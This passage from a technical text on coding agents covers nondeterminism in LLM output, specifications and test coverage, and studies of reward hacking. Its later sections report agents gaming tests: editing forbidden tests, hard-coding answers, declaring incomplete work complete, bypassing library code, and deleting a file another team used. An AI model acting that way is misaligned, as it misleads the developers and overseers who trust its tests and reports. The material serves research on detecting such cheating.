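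Uber addressed this with SubmitQueue, which builds changes together in advance and merges only those whose builds succeed. This takes a lot of computing, since even ten pending changes can combine in 1,024 ways. *CI at Scale* (Juloori, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system aborted many builds early and that small changes had to wait behind larger ones that conflicted with them. SubmitQueue also finds a conflict only if the combined code fails to build or fails a test, and there may be no test that checks the new page's total against the new units.

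### Regression tests as samples

Most codebases have no modifies clauses, and their regression tests have to do the job. Let W be the set of things a patch may change. The frame condition is then

for every starting state s and every x outside W: after(s, x) = before(s, x),

where before and after give the value of x before and after the program runs. A test starts from one state and looks at a few values, so it checks a handful of the cases that the formula covers. The shop's three tests start from three states and look only at the returned total. They don't sample the frame condition at all, and a fourth test that inspected the cart afterwards would check it for one cart.

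A regression suite contains the tests that earlier developers wrote for the features they were building and the faults they had already met. It isn't a random sample of the program's behaviour, so if 99% of the tests pass, it doesn't follow that 99% of everything else is unchanged. The suite best protects behaviour that somebody once expected to break, but unwanted side effects often appear where nobody saw a connection. Behaviour that callers unknowingly rely on is also poorly protected, unless their own tests happen to cover it.

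*Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (Abrich, 2026) examined how well a task's tests detect changes the task didn't call for. In the AppWorld benchmark, agents operate simulated everyday apps, and tests then check the apps' data. Abrich took correct solutions to 48 tasks and planted errors in them. The tests rejected all 168 solutions with missing or wrong work. Repeating the last action added extra data in five of the 16 task types, and the tests detected it in three. In one of the other two, an agent asks colleagues for their share of a dinner bill, and the tests accepted a solution that billed one colleague twice.

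Those tests did include a partial frame condition, which checked which tables had changed and that no existing payment request had been edited or deleted. The duplicate got through because the table of payment requests was supposed to change, like the cart in addItem, and the tests didn't count its new rows. Once they included a count for each of the two task types, they rejected all six duplicates. But in one earlier run, an agent asked to add songs to a queue had also started playing music, and that run passed both the original and repaired tests.

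These were tests of agents using apps, not regression tests of code. Abrich designed the errors after reading the tests, so the results show which errors the tests can miss but not how often they miss them. The audit also used a broader check that software teams could copy. AppWorld counts the changes to each table, and Abrich compared these counts with those of a correct run. This reveals an extra row in any table, even if nobody predicted where it would appear. The comparison covers every table but only one starting state, and counting rows does not show whether the values in them are right.

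AI safety researchers call a similar problem negative side effects. Dario Amodei and colleagues gave the example in 2016 of a robot that must move a box across a room and knocks over a vase on the way, because its objective covers only the box. The comparison holds when tests serve as an agent's objective. Abrich identifies three training methods that would give the duplicate payment request the same maximum reward as the correct solution, so training would not correct an agent that sends duplicates. The remedies differ, however. A robot's designer cannot list everything in a house or mend the vase, so researchers have looked for general ways to penalize an agent's impact. A developer can run a patch on a copy of the system, compare the data before and after, and discard the patch. This no longer works once the program is live, because restoring program A from version control does not recover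 the 2.70 that each customer underpaid.

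## Experiments that sample a model many times

The percentages in the shop example are hypothetical, but researchers can estimate such figures for a real model by giving it the same task many times and comparing the results. They have used this method to study how much programs differ between runs, why they differ, and whether a more exact prompt helps.

### Why the same prompt gives different code

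At each step a language model computes a score for every token it could write next, and the software that runs the model turns these scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. A setting called the temperature, T, controls how much chance there is in the draw. If token i has the score zᵢ, its probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T).

Suppose there are two possible tokens, with probabilities of 60% and 40% at temperature 1. The probability of the more likely token rises to 69% at temperature 0.5 and 98% at 0.1. At temperature 0, the software always picks the token with the highest score. Each token then becomes part of the input for the next step, so one different choice near the start can change the rest of the program.

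Software generates random draws from a starting number, the seed, and the same seed gives the same draws. Even with a fixed seed or a temperature of 0, identical prompts often produce different text because the model's scores vary slightly between runs.

The variation comes from rounding. Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an article from September 2025, gives this example:

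(0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ = 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) = 0.1.

A server handles requests from several users together in a batch, and its numerical routines, called kernels, divide up their sums differently for batches of different sizes. This changes the order of addition, which affects rounding. Where two tokens have almost equal scores, a small rounding difference can reverse their ranking. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a user can neither see nor control. A common explanation for the changing order was that the many cores of a graphics processor finish unpredictably, but when Thinking Machines Lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times on such a processor, the results were identical to the last bit.

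The company sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to a large Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature 0. It got 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were the same for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". With batch-invariant kernels, which add up each request's numbers in the same order whatever else is in the batch, all 1,000 texts were identical. These kernels were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with them, or 42 after some improvement.

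### What deterministic serving can guarantee

Two widely used open-source engines for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now have modes meant to remove this variation. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, define what such a mode should achieve. With the model and the deployment fixed, two requests with the same prompt and the same initial state of the random-number generator must get exactly the same scores at every position. They then varied four things that a server may change between requests:

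- which other requests share the batch;
- how the engine splits up a long prompt;
- whether the engine generated a stretch of text itself or received it as part of the prompt;
- whether it reuses stored calculations from an earlier request.

With a Llama model, vLLM's mode passed every comparison, and SGLang's passed with only one of the two attention kernels tested. With a Gemma model, both modes produced mismatches under all four variations. Qin and colleagues built their own engine, partly verified by machine-checked proof, and its scores matched in all 5,488 comparisons. A mismatch in the scores doesn't always change the text, because the same token can still score highest. But in *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) changed only the load on an SGLang server in its standard mode and got different answers to 33 of 1,319 school mathematics problems.

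Deterministic serving has become much faster. *LLM-42* (January 2026) describes a server handling eleven simultaneous requests, where making one of them deterministic cut total output by 56% because the whole batch had to use slower kernels. *CoRun* (2026) pads each batch to control its shape, and reports 15% to 324% more output than batch-invariant methods. Xin and colleagues keep the fast kernels and hold constant only the few values through which the batch affects which kernel is used. Their system took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard serving, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for the engines' own deterministic modes. A team that runs an open-weight model on its own machines can therefore get repeatable text with a modest slowdown.

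Customers of a hosted model can change only the sampling settings that the provider exposes. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) notes, for example, that GPT-5 doesn't let users set the temperature.

Even a perfect guarantee covers only an identical prompt in an identical deployment. In *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which fill in many tokens at once over several passes. Ten launches with the same seed gave identical results. But when they changed the type of graphics processor or the numerical precision, the code's text differed in 34% to 55% of comparisons, though its pass-or-fail test result differed in only 3% to 10%.

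A coding agent's prompt is harder to keep identical because it grows to include the files the agent reads and the output of the commands it runs. If a colleague renames a function, or the test runner prints a different duration, the prompt changes and the guarantee no longer applies. Even small changes can affect the results. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) cites earlier work in which changing the spacing, punctuation or ordering of examples substantially shifted models' performance without altering the meaning.

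Deterministic serving is useful for replaying a past run, for instance to investigate a fault. It is much less useful to a spec-as-source team, which regenerates the code because the specification has changed. At temperature 0, the shop's model might write A every time, then switch to writing B every time after someone adds a comma to the specification.

### How alike the programs are

Ouyang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) made the first systematic measurements in *An Empirical Study of the Non-determinism of ChatGPT in Code Generation*. They took 829 programming tasks from three collections, asked GPT-3.5 for a Python program five times per task, and ran all five programs on the collection's tests. They recorded what each program returned as well as whether it passed, so they could also tell whether two wrong programs gave the same output.

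| Collection | Tasks | Test outputs on which two programs agreed (temperature 1) | Tasks with no test on which all five agreed (temperature 1) | The same at temperature 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeContests | 165 | 27% | 75.8% | 43.6% |
| APPS | 500 | 47% | 51.0% | 27.4% |
| HumanEval | 164 | 67% | 47.6% | 18.3% |

The fourth column is easy to misread because a single program that differs from the other four prevents unanimous agreement. On HumanEval, the easiest of the collections, nearly half of the tasks had no test on which all five programs agreed, yet pairs of programs agreed on two thirds of the outputs on average.

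The shop example shows how much such measures can differ. With rejection sampling, the agent delivered program A in 63.2% of runs, B in 26.3% and C in 10.5%. At those rates, two runs deliver the same program 48% of the time, and five runs all deliver the same program 10% of the time. If programs count as the same whenever they return the same total, A and B are equivalent, and the figures rise to 81% and 57%. An agreement figure therefore means little unless researchers also report the number of runs and what they compared.

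Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, measure agreement between runs in two ways. TARr@N, the total agreement rate over raw output, is the share of questions on which N runs give exactly the same text. TARa@N is the share on which they give the same final answer, even if the surrounding text differs. They ran five models ten times on eight tasks, with settings that should have removed all randomness. Accuracy still varied by up to 15% between runs, and no model gave repeatable accuracy on every task. According to *PromptResponse* (2026), the tasks tested reasoning and knowledge rather than programming, so the size of the effect may not carry over to code.

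One result from Ouyang and colleagues fits the later explanation about batches. At temperature 0, five programs generated in a single request were almost always identical, but when the programs came from five separate requests, all five agreed on only 37% of test outputs for CodeContests. Programs from one request probably shared a batch, while separate requests would have reached the server under different loads. Ouyang and colleagues didn't draw this conclusion, and the cause was still in dispute at the time.

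Their data also show that programs can become more consistent without becoming more correct. On CodeContests, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 raised the share of test outputs on which all five programs agreed from 9% to 37%, but the average share of tests passed went from 16% to 15%.

GPT-3.5 is long obsolete, so these figures are mainly of historical interest. In the same study, GPT-4 was more consistent at temperature 1. It left 46% of CodeContests tasks with no test on which all the generated programs agreed, compared with 76% for GPT-3.5. At temperature 0, the two models were about equally consistent.

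Later studies that generate several programs per task have mostly compared failure rates rather than the programs themselves. Mahmud, Sikder and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Safety*, had three open-weight models each write three sets of C++ programs for 851 competition tasks, with one program per task in each set. They ran the programs with sanitizers, tools that detect errors, such as reading outside an array, while a program runs. For each model, the share of programs with such an error differed by at most 1.8 percentage points between the three sets. The rate was stable, but different tasks may have gone wrong each time, and the programs for a given task may have had little in common.

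Mahmud and colleagues also found sanitizer errors in 14 of the 764 generated programs that had passed every test they ran. The sanitizers used the same inputs as the tests, so these programs performed an illegal operation but still produced the correct output. As with program B and its altered cart, the inputs were adequate, but the tests checked only the output. The error rate was higher among human programs that passed (27 of 748), though a much larger share of the human programs passed.

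Tests that a model writes vary too. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* had GPT-5 write test cases for the same 43 requirements three times. The overall success rate was close to 96% each time, but the number of valid test cases changed between runs for ten of the requirements.

### Repeated runs of coding agents

An agent makes many more choices than a model that answers once, and each choice affects what it reads next. Bjarnason and colleagues tested three open-weight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from Python projects. They ran each model in two agent programs and at two temperatures, and repeated every combination ten times, for a total of 60,000 runs. The best and worst of a combination's ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points apart, and setting the temperature to 0 did not reduce the spread.

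They also looked for the first token at which two runs of the same task differed. For one model, DeepSWE-preview, the median position was the fifth token at its normal temperature and the 56th at temperature 0, both very early in a long run. Two runs of another model at temperature 0 had the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file and put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched a whole directory and solved the task.

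A score averaged over 500 tasks hides most of this. Two other measures bring it out. For a task that the agent solved in c of m runs, pick k of those runs at random. Then

pass@k = the chance that at least one of them succeeded = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k),

pass^k = the chance that all of them succeeded = C(c, k) / C(m, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. A task solved in eight runs out of ten counts as 100% towards pass@5 but only 22% towards pass^5. The reported figures are averages over all tasks.

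Devstral-2, the strongest of the three models, solved an average of 63.5% of tasks with one of the agent programs, with a standard deviation of only 1.1 points between runs. In five runs, it would solve 76.2% of tasks at least once (pass@5) and 49.1% every time (pass^5). The difference, 27.1%, is the share of tasks it would solve in some runs but not others. For DeepSWE-preview, that share was 37.4%.

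The unpredictability was concentrated in certain tasks, though. If Devstral-2 had had the same 63.5% chance on every task, it would have solved only about 10% of tasks five times in a row. It solved 49.1%, which means that it solved many tasks nearly every time and that the uncertain ones formed a distinct group. A developer can find out which group a task belongs to by running it several times, at some expense. But even pass^k measures only whether the patches pass. Five successful patches may be five different programs that affect the rest of the codebase differently.

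More recent models may vary less between runs. *EvoWeb* (2026) had agents carry out ten successive requests on each of 32 web applications, and repeated the full evaluation three times for models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The standard deviation of the overall grade was 0.004 for Claude Fable 5 and about 0.025 for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8. These estimates are rough because they come from three repeats, and, as with Devstral-2, the average can be steady even when results on single applications vary widely.

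The opposite design repeats one task many times. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) gave agents a working program that predicts flight delays and told them to improve it. They ran each of six agent-model pairings 52 times and scored the results on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one. The original program scored 0.715.

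Scores from repeated runs of a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, which is larger than the 0.0095 gap between the average scores of the best and worst pairings. In comparisons based on three runs each, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. Rerunning the same program changed its score by only about 0.0002, so almost all of the variation came from differences in quality between the programs the agents wrote.

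A task like this has no single correct result, so we should expect more variation than with total(cart, code). But the instructions included exact rules about data, and ten of the 312 runs broke them, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation. Those ten included the seven highest scores, so anyone who simply kept the best-scoring program would have chosen one that broke the rules. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka first rejected the programs that broke the rules and then kept the best of three attempts, the median score rose by 0.0081 over a single attempt. Repeated sampling is therefore useful, but the rules were reliably enforced only when someone checked the code against them.

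### Making the prompt more exact

None of these experiments changed what the prompt asked for, but Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) did so systematically in *More Than a Score*. They produced 41 prompts for each of 284 programming tasks, ranging from a bare function name with its parameters to a full description with every step spelled out. The prompts in between were either summaries of 10 to 200 words or the full description with some paragraphs or sentences removed. The researchers tested eight models with up to 70 billion parameters on these prompts.

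On HumanEval, one of the Qwen models solved 28% of tasks when given only the function line, 80% with a 50-word summary, 86% with 100 words, 92% with 200 words and 86% with the full description. On a harder set of tasks, which required code that runs on several processor cores at once, the same model solved 48% with only the function line, 80% with 200 words and 97% with the full description, compared with 67% with the set's original prompts. The most useful additions to the prompts were exact descriptions of inputs and outputs, instructions for unusual cases, and a breakdown into steps.

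Two features of the design make the top figures higher than a developer should expect. GPT-4.1 was given a correct solution when it wrote the full descriptions, and Zi and colleagues edited or regenerated 25 of them until this same Qwen model did well with them. A developer who could write such a description would already know how to solve the problem, which is close to the sceptics' complaint that an exact specification is already a program.

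The study measured average correctness, not how much repeated answers differ, but the two are connected. If a model passes 97% of the time on average and its runs are independent, five runs will all pass on at least 85% of tasks. Programs that pass also give the same outputs on the tested inputs, except where the tests accept more than one. A more detailed prompt can therefore make tested behaviour more predictable by making it correct more often.

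Ouyang and colleagues had found that tasks with longer descriptions tended to produce less similar programs, which seems to contradict Zi and colleagues' result. But Ouyang and colleagues compared different tasks, and long descriptions often belong to complicated problems. Zi and colleagues kept the task the same and changed only the description, which is the better test of whether detail helps. Ouyang and colleagues made one such comparison, at temperature 0. Asking for concise code made the five programs more alike, while asking the model to reason step by step before writing the code made them less alike; the reasoning adds text before the code, which gives two runs more places to diverge.

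Another approach uses differences between programs to find what the prompt left unclear. Monperrus's heuristic was that a specification is ambiguous wherever two implementations visibly differ. *Automated Repair of Ambiguous Problem Descriptions for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2025) presents SpecFix, a tool that automates a similar idea. It analyses the distribution of programs a model writes from a description, repairs that distribution using input-output examples, then rewrites the description to match. Leading models of the time wrote significantly better code from the repaired descriptions.

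The shop owner could collect 95 programs that pass the three tests and run each on a 5-cent item with SAVE10. About 85 would return 4.5 cents, and the other ten or so would return a rounded amount. This would show that the specification doesn't determine whether to round. The owner could then add a sentence about rounding and sample again to check whether the new programs agree.

The method works only if the programs differ, the inputs expose the difference, and the comparison covers the carts as well as the totals. If the model wrote B every time, the carts and totals would match across all samples, and the comparison would not reveal that every program changes the customer's prices.

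## Experiments that vary the specification or let the agent run the tests

Making a prompt more exact mainly means adding detail about inputs and outputs when the task is a short exercise, but for a whole program, a developer can also tell the agent how to divide the code. Golatkar and colleagues argued from theory that users should do this, and they also tried it on real agents.

### Seven specifications for the same program

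Golatkar and colleagues took finished programs, derived several specifications from each, and hid the originals. An agent then had to write the program again from the task description and one of the specifications. They illustrate the seven versions with a small module for lending library books.

| Specification | What the agent receives |
|---|---|
| Task only | a description of the module and its public functions |
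| Concrete behaviours | numbered examples, such as: with 5 copies of "poems", lending 2 leaves 3 available |
| Behavioural tests | the same kind of example as runnable tests |
| Design document | prose about the components, their data and their behaviour |
| Function stubs | code that declares every module, data type and function but leaves the functions empty |
| Local contracts | stubs with conditions for each function, such as: if `lend` returns False, all copy counts stay the same |
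| Global invariants | local contracts plus rules that span several functions, such as: available and lent copies always add up to the copies owned |

Concrete behaviours and tests are behavioural specifications, while everything from the design document down is structural. The contracts and invariants are sentences in comments or documents, and no verifier checks them. Some are frame conditions, like the one about a refused loan.

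The experiments used four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna, Qwen3.8-27B and GLM 5.2. The tasks came from three benchmarks. SCBench supplied 35 programming problems. SDDBench consists of 13 public Python libraries, which Golatkar and colleagues renamed so that models would be less likely to recognize them. ProgramBench supplied 20 existing programs, such as the compression tool xz. The agent could run these programs but could not read their source code.

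When agents received only the task description, their programs passed an average of 71.7% of the scoring tests on SCBench and 29.0% on SDDBench. The best structural specifications raised these averages to 89.2% and 74.2%, while behavioural specifications added at most 9.4 percentage points. Across all three benchmarks, programs written with the best behavioural specification failed 40.7% of the tests, compared with 21.0% for the best structural one.

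The ProgramBench results are the strongest evidence here that tests alone are not enough. The agents could run the original program on any input, which in principle gave them a complete specification of its behaviour, but their programs passed only 61.5% of the hidden tests. Golatkar and colleagues then gave the agent tests as well. According to their appendix, they kept about a quarter of each program's tests for scoring and supplied none, a third, two thirds or all of the rest. The main text describes this more loosely, as supplying the hidden tests. More tests helped, but the average pass rate on the hidden tests stayed below 100% however many the agent was given.

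This agrees with the theory, but it also has a simpler explanation. Some of these programs are large, and an agent may fail to rebuild one because the work is hard, even if it has all the information it needs. The pass rate can't separate the two causes, but another comparison helps a little. When the agent could run the original, adding a skeleton with local contracts raised the average pass rate from 64.0% to 70.9%, and global invariants raised it to 73.7%. An agent with a skeleton and only 20 queries to the original also did better than one with up to 160 curated examples and no skeleton. So some of the difficulty lay in organizing the program or knowing which inputs to try, and more examples did not remove it.

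The skeletons also affected the code in ways the tests could not detect. Golatkar and colleagues measured "erosion", the share of a program's complexity that is in functions with many branches, weighted by their length. On SCBench, erosion was 0.66 with only the task description, 0.56 with function stubs and as much as 0.73 with behavioural specifications. On SDDBench, the figures were 0.41, 0.24 and 0.43. One possible explanation is that an agent working from examples alone adds a branch for each one.

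### When more detail stops helping

Code-like skeletons did better than prose. In a smaller comparison with nine codebases, Golatkar and colleagues kept adding sections to an architecture document until the agent's input was four to seven times as long. The average pass rate rose from 61% to 71% on the SCBench problems and from 40.1% to 52.8% on the SDDBench libraries, but it always stayed below the rate for the best code-like specification.

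Skeletons can also become too detailed. The drop in smaller models' accuracy mentioned earlier came when Golatkar and colleagues added further correct contracts to their best skeleton. *Constraint Decay*, by Dente and colleagues, found a larger effect. According to Canedo's summary in *Architecture as Capability Equalizer for Coding Agents* (2026), adding architectural rules to a fixed description of a program's interface lowered performance by an average of 30 percentage points across 80 tasks and seven models.

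That seems to contradict the gains from skeletons, but the two kinds of detail may work differently. A list of functions known to work together is part of a solution, while a rule such as "services may not call each other" adds a requirement that the solution has to meet.

Smaller models gained most from a skeleton of the right size. On SCBench, global invariants raised GPT-5.6 Luna's pass rate from 67% to 90%. On SDDBench, its pass rate rose from 21.1% to 79.5%. Luna came within about 5 to 8 percentage points of GPT-5.6 Sol's best results, at roughly one-fifteenth of the cost on SCBench and one twenty-sixth on SDDBench. These costs exclude the work of producing the specification.

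### What a skeleton gives away

Leaving out that work matters because the skeletons were derived from finished programs, so they record decisions that somebody had already made and found to work. Golatkar and colleagues show how valuable such decisions can be with the example of NumPy, a Python library for numerical work. Its indexing rules would take many examples to specify, but most of them follow from the single decision to treat an array as a view of a block of memory. A developer who puts that decision in the specification has done much of the hard thinking for the agent.

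The examples and tests came from the same finished programs, but their outputs reveal less than a skeleton does about how the original works. A skeleton may even help a model remember the original, since the SDDBench libraries are public and Golatkar and colleagues concede that a model might still recognize them after renaming. The experiments therefore measure the value of a skeleton known to be good, not how well agents do with one that a developer writes before the program exists.

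*How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (Onagh and Nayebi, 2026) studied specifications that people wrote themselves. Each of the 72 participants used ChatGPT-4o, now an old model, to write a short Python program that either suggested meeting times or checked whether a set of requests could share limited resources. A third wrote no specification. Another third filled in a light template with headings such as goal, inputs, outputs and acceptance criteria. The rest had a longer template, which also asked for invariants, forbidden behaviour, edge cases and rules for choosing between equally valid results.

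Compared with no specification, the light template reduced failures on 33 hidden tests by only 8.7%, while the longer one reduced them by 47.2% and reduced violations of invariants by 66.1%. The longer template required a description of the code's behaviour but not of how to divide it into parts, so describing behaviour in detail can help a lot if the description covers the right things. But Onagh and Nayebi sorted their hidden tests into categories that closely match the longer template's extra headings, so the template may have worked partly as a list of what the tests would check.

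After the first submission, every participant received a new requirement, for example that no meeting on a Friday may start after 15:00. More of the programs with detailed specifications than without them then failed tests they had previously passed, but each lost less of its earlier behaviour. Detailed specifications also made participants more cautious in predicting what share of the hidden tests their programs would pass. Participants without them overestimated that share by about 23 percentage points.

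In *SpecFirst* (2026), one agent examines an existing program and writes a behavioural specification for another agent to follow. On 50 tasks with the model GPT-5.4-mini, specifications in all three formats tested led to better programs than no specification, and Markdown with fixed headings did best. Behavioural specifications are therefore useful, even if they helped less than skeletons in Golatkar and colleagues' experiments.

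### Fewer errors and less variation

Golatkar and colleagues report how many tests the programs failed, but not how much repeated runs differed. As with more exact prompts, fewer failures mean more agreement on the tested inputs. With the best structural specifications on SCBench, on average two runs must both pass at least 78.4% of the tests, compared with 43.4% for the task description alone. These figures don't measure how alike the programs are in other respects.

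Canedo did repeat runs, though only three times for each combination of model and specification. The task was to build a small project-management system with seven components. Canedo described one architecture in five formats, from ordinary prose to diagrams to typed code interfaces, and gave each to six models. A model then graded the resulting programs from 1 to 10.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the two strongest models tested, the average grades for the five formats ranged from 8.33 to 8.50. Single runs varied much more, from 7.25 to 9.50, and both extremes came from the same diagram-based format. The three runs from plain prose were within 0.25 of one another. Three runs are too few to show that prose is more predictable, and Sonnet 4.6 also did the grading. But there is no sign here that a more formal specification makes a strong model more consistent.

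One pair of requirements shows where such variation can come from. The specification required the system to notify the person assigned to a task whenever somebody commented on it, but forbade the part that handles comments from calling the part that holds that person's identity. Under the prose specification, some runs passed the information through the router, some intercepted messages between components, and some silently broke the rule. All five formats stated both requirements, but the agent still had to reconcile them.

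The format of the specification mattered for weaker models. Gemini 2.5 Flash implemented 33% of the required web addresses when given prose and 100% when given typed interfaces. A specification can therefore make a weak model's code much more complete while doing little to reduce the differences between runs of a strong model.

### One component built eighteen times

While the experiments so far varied what agents read, *Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) kept the specification fixed and varied whether agents could run the tests. All three researchers work at Microsoft. Their specification was a working program, the table component of Microsoft's Fluent UI, which is about 5,800 lines of code written with React, a framework for web interfaces. The agents had to reproduce it as a reusable library for Angular, a different framework, and could look at the original if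 they were unsure how something should behave.

Ma and colleagues prepared 222 tests that operate a web page in a browser and check one behaviour each, such as whether clicking a column heading sorts the rows. The original passes all of them. Agents with access to the tests could run them any number of times, but saw only each test's name and whether it passed. These agents also had to build a demo application around their library, because a browser can test a component only when it appears on a page.

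Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each did the task nine times in GitHub's Copilot CLI. In three runs, each model had no tests. In another three, it had the tests and an instruction to treat them "as a development aid, not as the goal". In the last three, it had the tests and a looser prompt without that instruction.

The score alone would not show whether the agents had built a library. The instructions asked for reusable building blocks and ruled out a single large demo, but the tests checked only the demo. Similarly, if the shop owner ordered a pricing module for several pages but tested only the checkout page, an agent could write the calculation into that page, leave the module empty, and still pass every test.

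Ma and colleagues therefore inspected four subsystems in each program (row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation), checking whether the library contained each one and whether the demo used the library's version. Each entry in the table below is one run's score out of 222. The number in brackets is how many of the four subsystems the library lacked or the demo bypassed.

| Model | No tests | Tests, described as an aid | Tests, looser prompt |
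|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 177 (0), 165 (0), 189 (0) | 222 (0), 222 (0), 222 (0) | 222 (0), 222 (1), 222 (3) |
| GPT-5.5 | 148 (0), 166 (0), 173 (0) | 221 (3), 222 (3), 161 (0) | 222 (3), 221 (4), 221 (3) |

In the run that scored 161, the agent had access to the tests but never ran them. It took about nine minutes and produced a library with no demo, much like the runs without tests. In the other 11 runs with access, the agents used the tests and scored 221 or 222.

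Scores differed by up to 41 without the tests and by at most 1 once agents used them, so the runs became almost identical in the behaviour the tests checked. The instructions also explicitly asked for certain subsystems, but the number missing or bypassed in those 11 runs ranged from 0 to 4. One GPT-5.5 program was a single file of 1,758 lines with no library.

Of the 20 missing or bypassed subsystems, the library lacked eight. It contained the other 12, but the demo used its own copy of the code instead. A bypassed subsystem is easy to overlook because the library seems complete. A developer who installs the library will run code that none of the 222 tests covered.

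To confirm that these 12 subsystems were unused, Ma and colleagues replaced the central function of each with one that did nothing, then ran the subsystem's tests again. Column resizing, for example, has 29 tests. In a Claude program whose demo used the library, disabling the library's resize function made 12 of the 29 tests fail. In a GPT-5.5 program whose demo had its own copy, all 29 still passed. Disabling the library's version didn't change the test results for any of the 12 bypassed subsystems. Three subsystems that the inspection had classed as properly used all failed tests when disabled.

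The agents' own notes are consistent with this. In one of the GPT-5.5 runs, the agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe". It then declared the component library complete in its closing message, although three of the four subsystems were missing. All three programs that Claude wrote without tests also included a file that lets other projects install the library, and 10 or 11 files of Claude's own tests. None of its six programs from the runs with tests had either.

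Ma and colleagues present their 18 runs of one task as evidence that the problem exists and leave open how common it is. They ran each combination only three times, so the apparent difference between the two prompts for Claude may be chance. The looser prompt also differed from the other in several ways at once. Both models ran in the same Copilot product, and stronger models have appeared since.

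The results of the runs without tests also need careful interpretation, because those runs produced no demos and Ma and colleagues wrote one by hand for each library. They designed these demos to call the library, so the zeros in the first column are less informative than the others. One score fell from 170 to 148 after they corrected a handwritten demo. They estimate that the remaining errors affect one to eight tests per run, which is too few to explain the gap between 189 and 222.

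One remedy is for the people who order a library to write the demo and have the agent write only the library, so that the tests can no longer pass without it. Ma and colleagues needed six hand-made demos because each agent had designed its own way of calling the sorting, selection and resizing code. If a skeleton had fixed how to call those functions in advance, one demo would have worked for every run. Alternatively, a team could add the disabling check to its test suite and reject any program whose tests still pass when the library does nothing. Either way, somebody has to turn the request for a reusable library into something a program can check.

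### Programs that pass by cheating

Ma and colleagues do not call this cheating, because the tests were fair and the agents made the tested behaviour work. Researchers use the term reward hacking when an agent makes the tests pass without implementing the behaviour they check. It isn't always easy to tell the two apart from results alone.

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) gave agents 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a reader for a data format to an operating system kernel. The visible tests checked features one at a time, and hidden tests combined them. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test used both in one query. According to the specification, both features were required and people would use them together.

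Every model passed nearly all the visible tests, but scores on the hidden tests were much lower, especially for weaker models and longer programs. Zhao and colleagues found that in the worst tenth of runs, the gap between the two scores grew by about 27 percentage points for each tenfold increase in code size, though size explained only about a fifth of the variation in the gap. They treat the whole gap as reward hacking, which seems too broad, because an agent that honestly tried to make joining and grouping work together, and failed, would produce the same gap. But one program that was supposed to be a compiler was clearly reward hacking, because its 2,900 lines recognized the visible test inputs and returned stored answers.

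In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) detected cheating more cleanly by altering tests to contradict the written specification and telling the agent to follow the specification. A program that follows the specification must then fail, so if the program passes, the agent has cheated. When the researchers changed one expected result in tasks from real Python projects, GPT-5, a leading model at the time, passed 76% of the impossible tasks, compared with 2.9% of short, single-function exercises altered in the same way.

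Some agents edited the tests, though the instructions forbade it. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, or objects that compared as equal to anything. A few programs counted how often the test had called a function and changed the answer accordingly. In the shop, such a program could return 27 on the first call and the value needed to pass the next test on the second. This would look much like program B's fault but serve a different purpose.

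The cheating rate depended heavily on how the agent was instructed and what it was allowed to do. On one set of exercises, a stricter prompt cut GPT-5's rate from 92% to 1%. On the real projects, giving it the option to stop and ask for a person cut the rate from 54% to 9% in tasks whose tests contradicted one another. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but agents then solved fewer of the tasks that were possible. Letting agents read the tests but not edit them avoided most of that loss, though they could still write code for particular test cases.

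Newer models differ widely in how often they cheat. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, lists how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. A Ukrainian news report, InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), also gives rates of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

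Even a low rate of cheating adds up when a team regenerates its code often. If a team did so 50 times and these percentages applied to its project, the chance of at least one cheat would be about 33% at a rate of 0.8% and 88% at 4.1%. The true figures could be much lower, since Gray Swan designs its scenarios to look for cheating and a team's tasks may prompt less of it.

Some of the behaviour in these scenarios is not about test results. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a store of compiled files shared by several teams. The agent deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using. This freed up space, so a test that measured only free space would have passed. Whether the deletion did harm depended on who else was using the file, just as the harm from program B depends on who uses the cart next.

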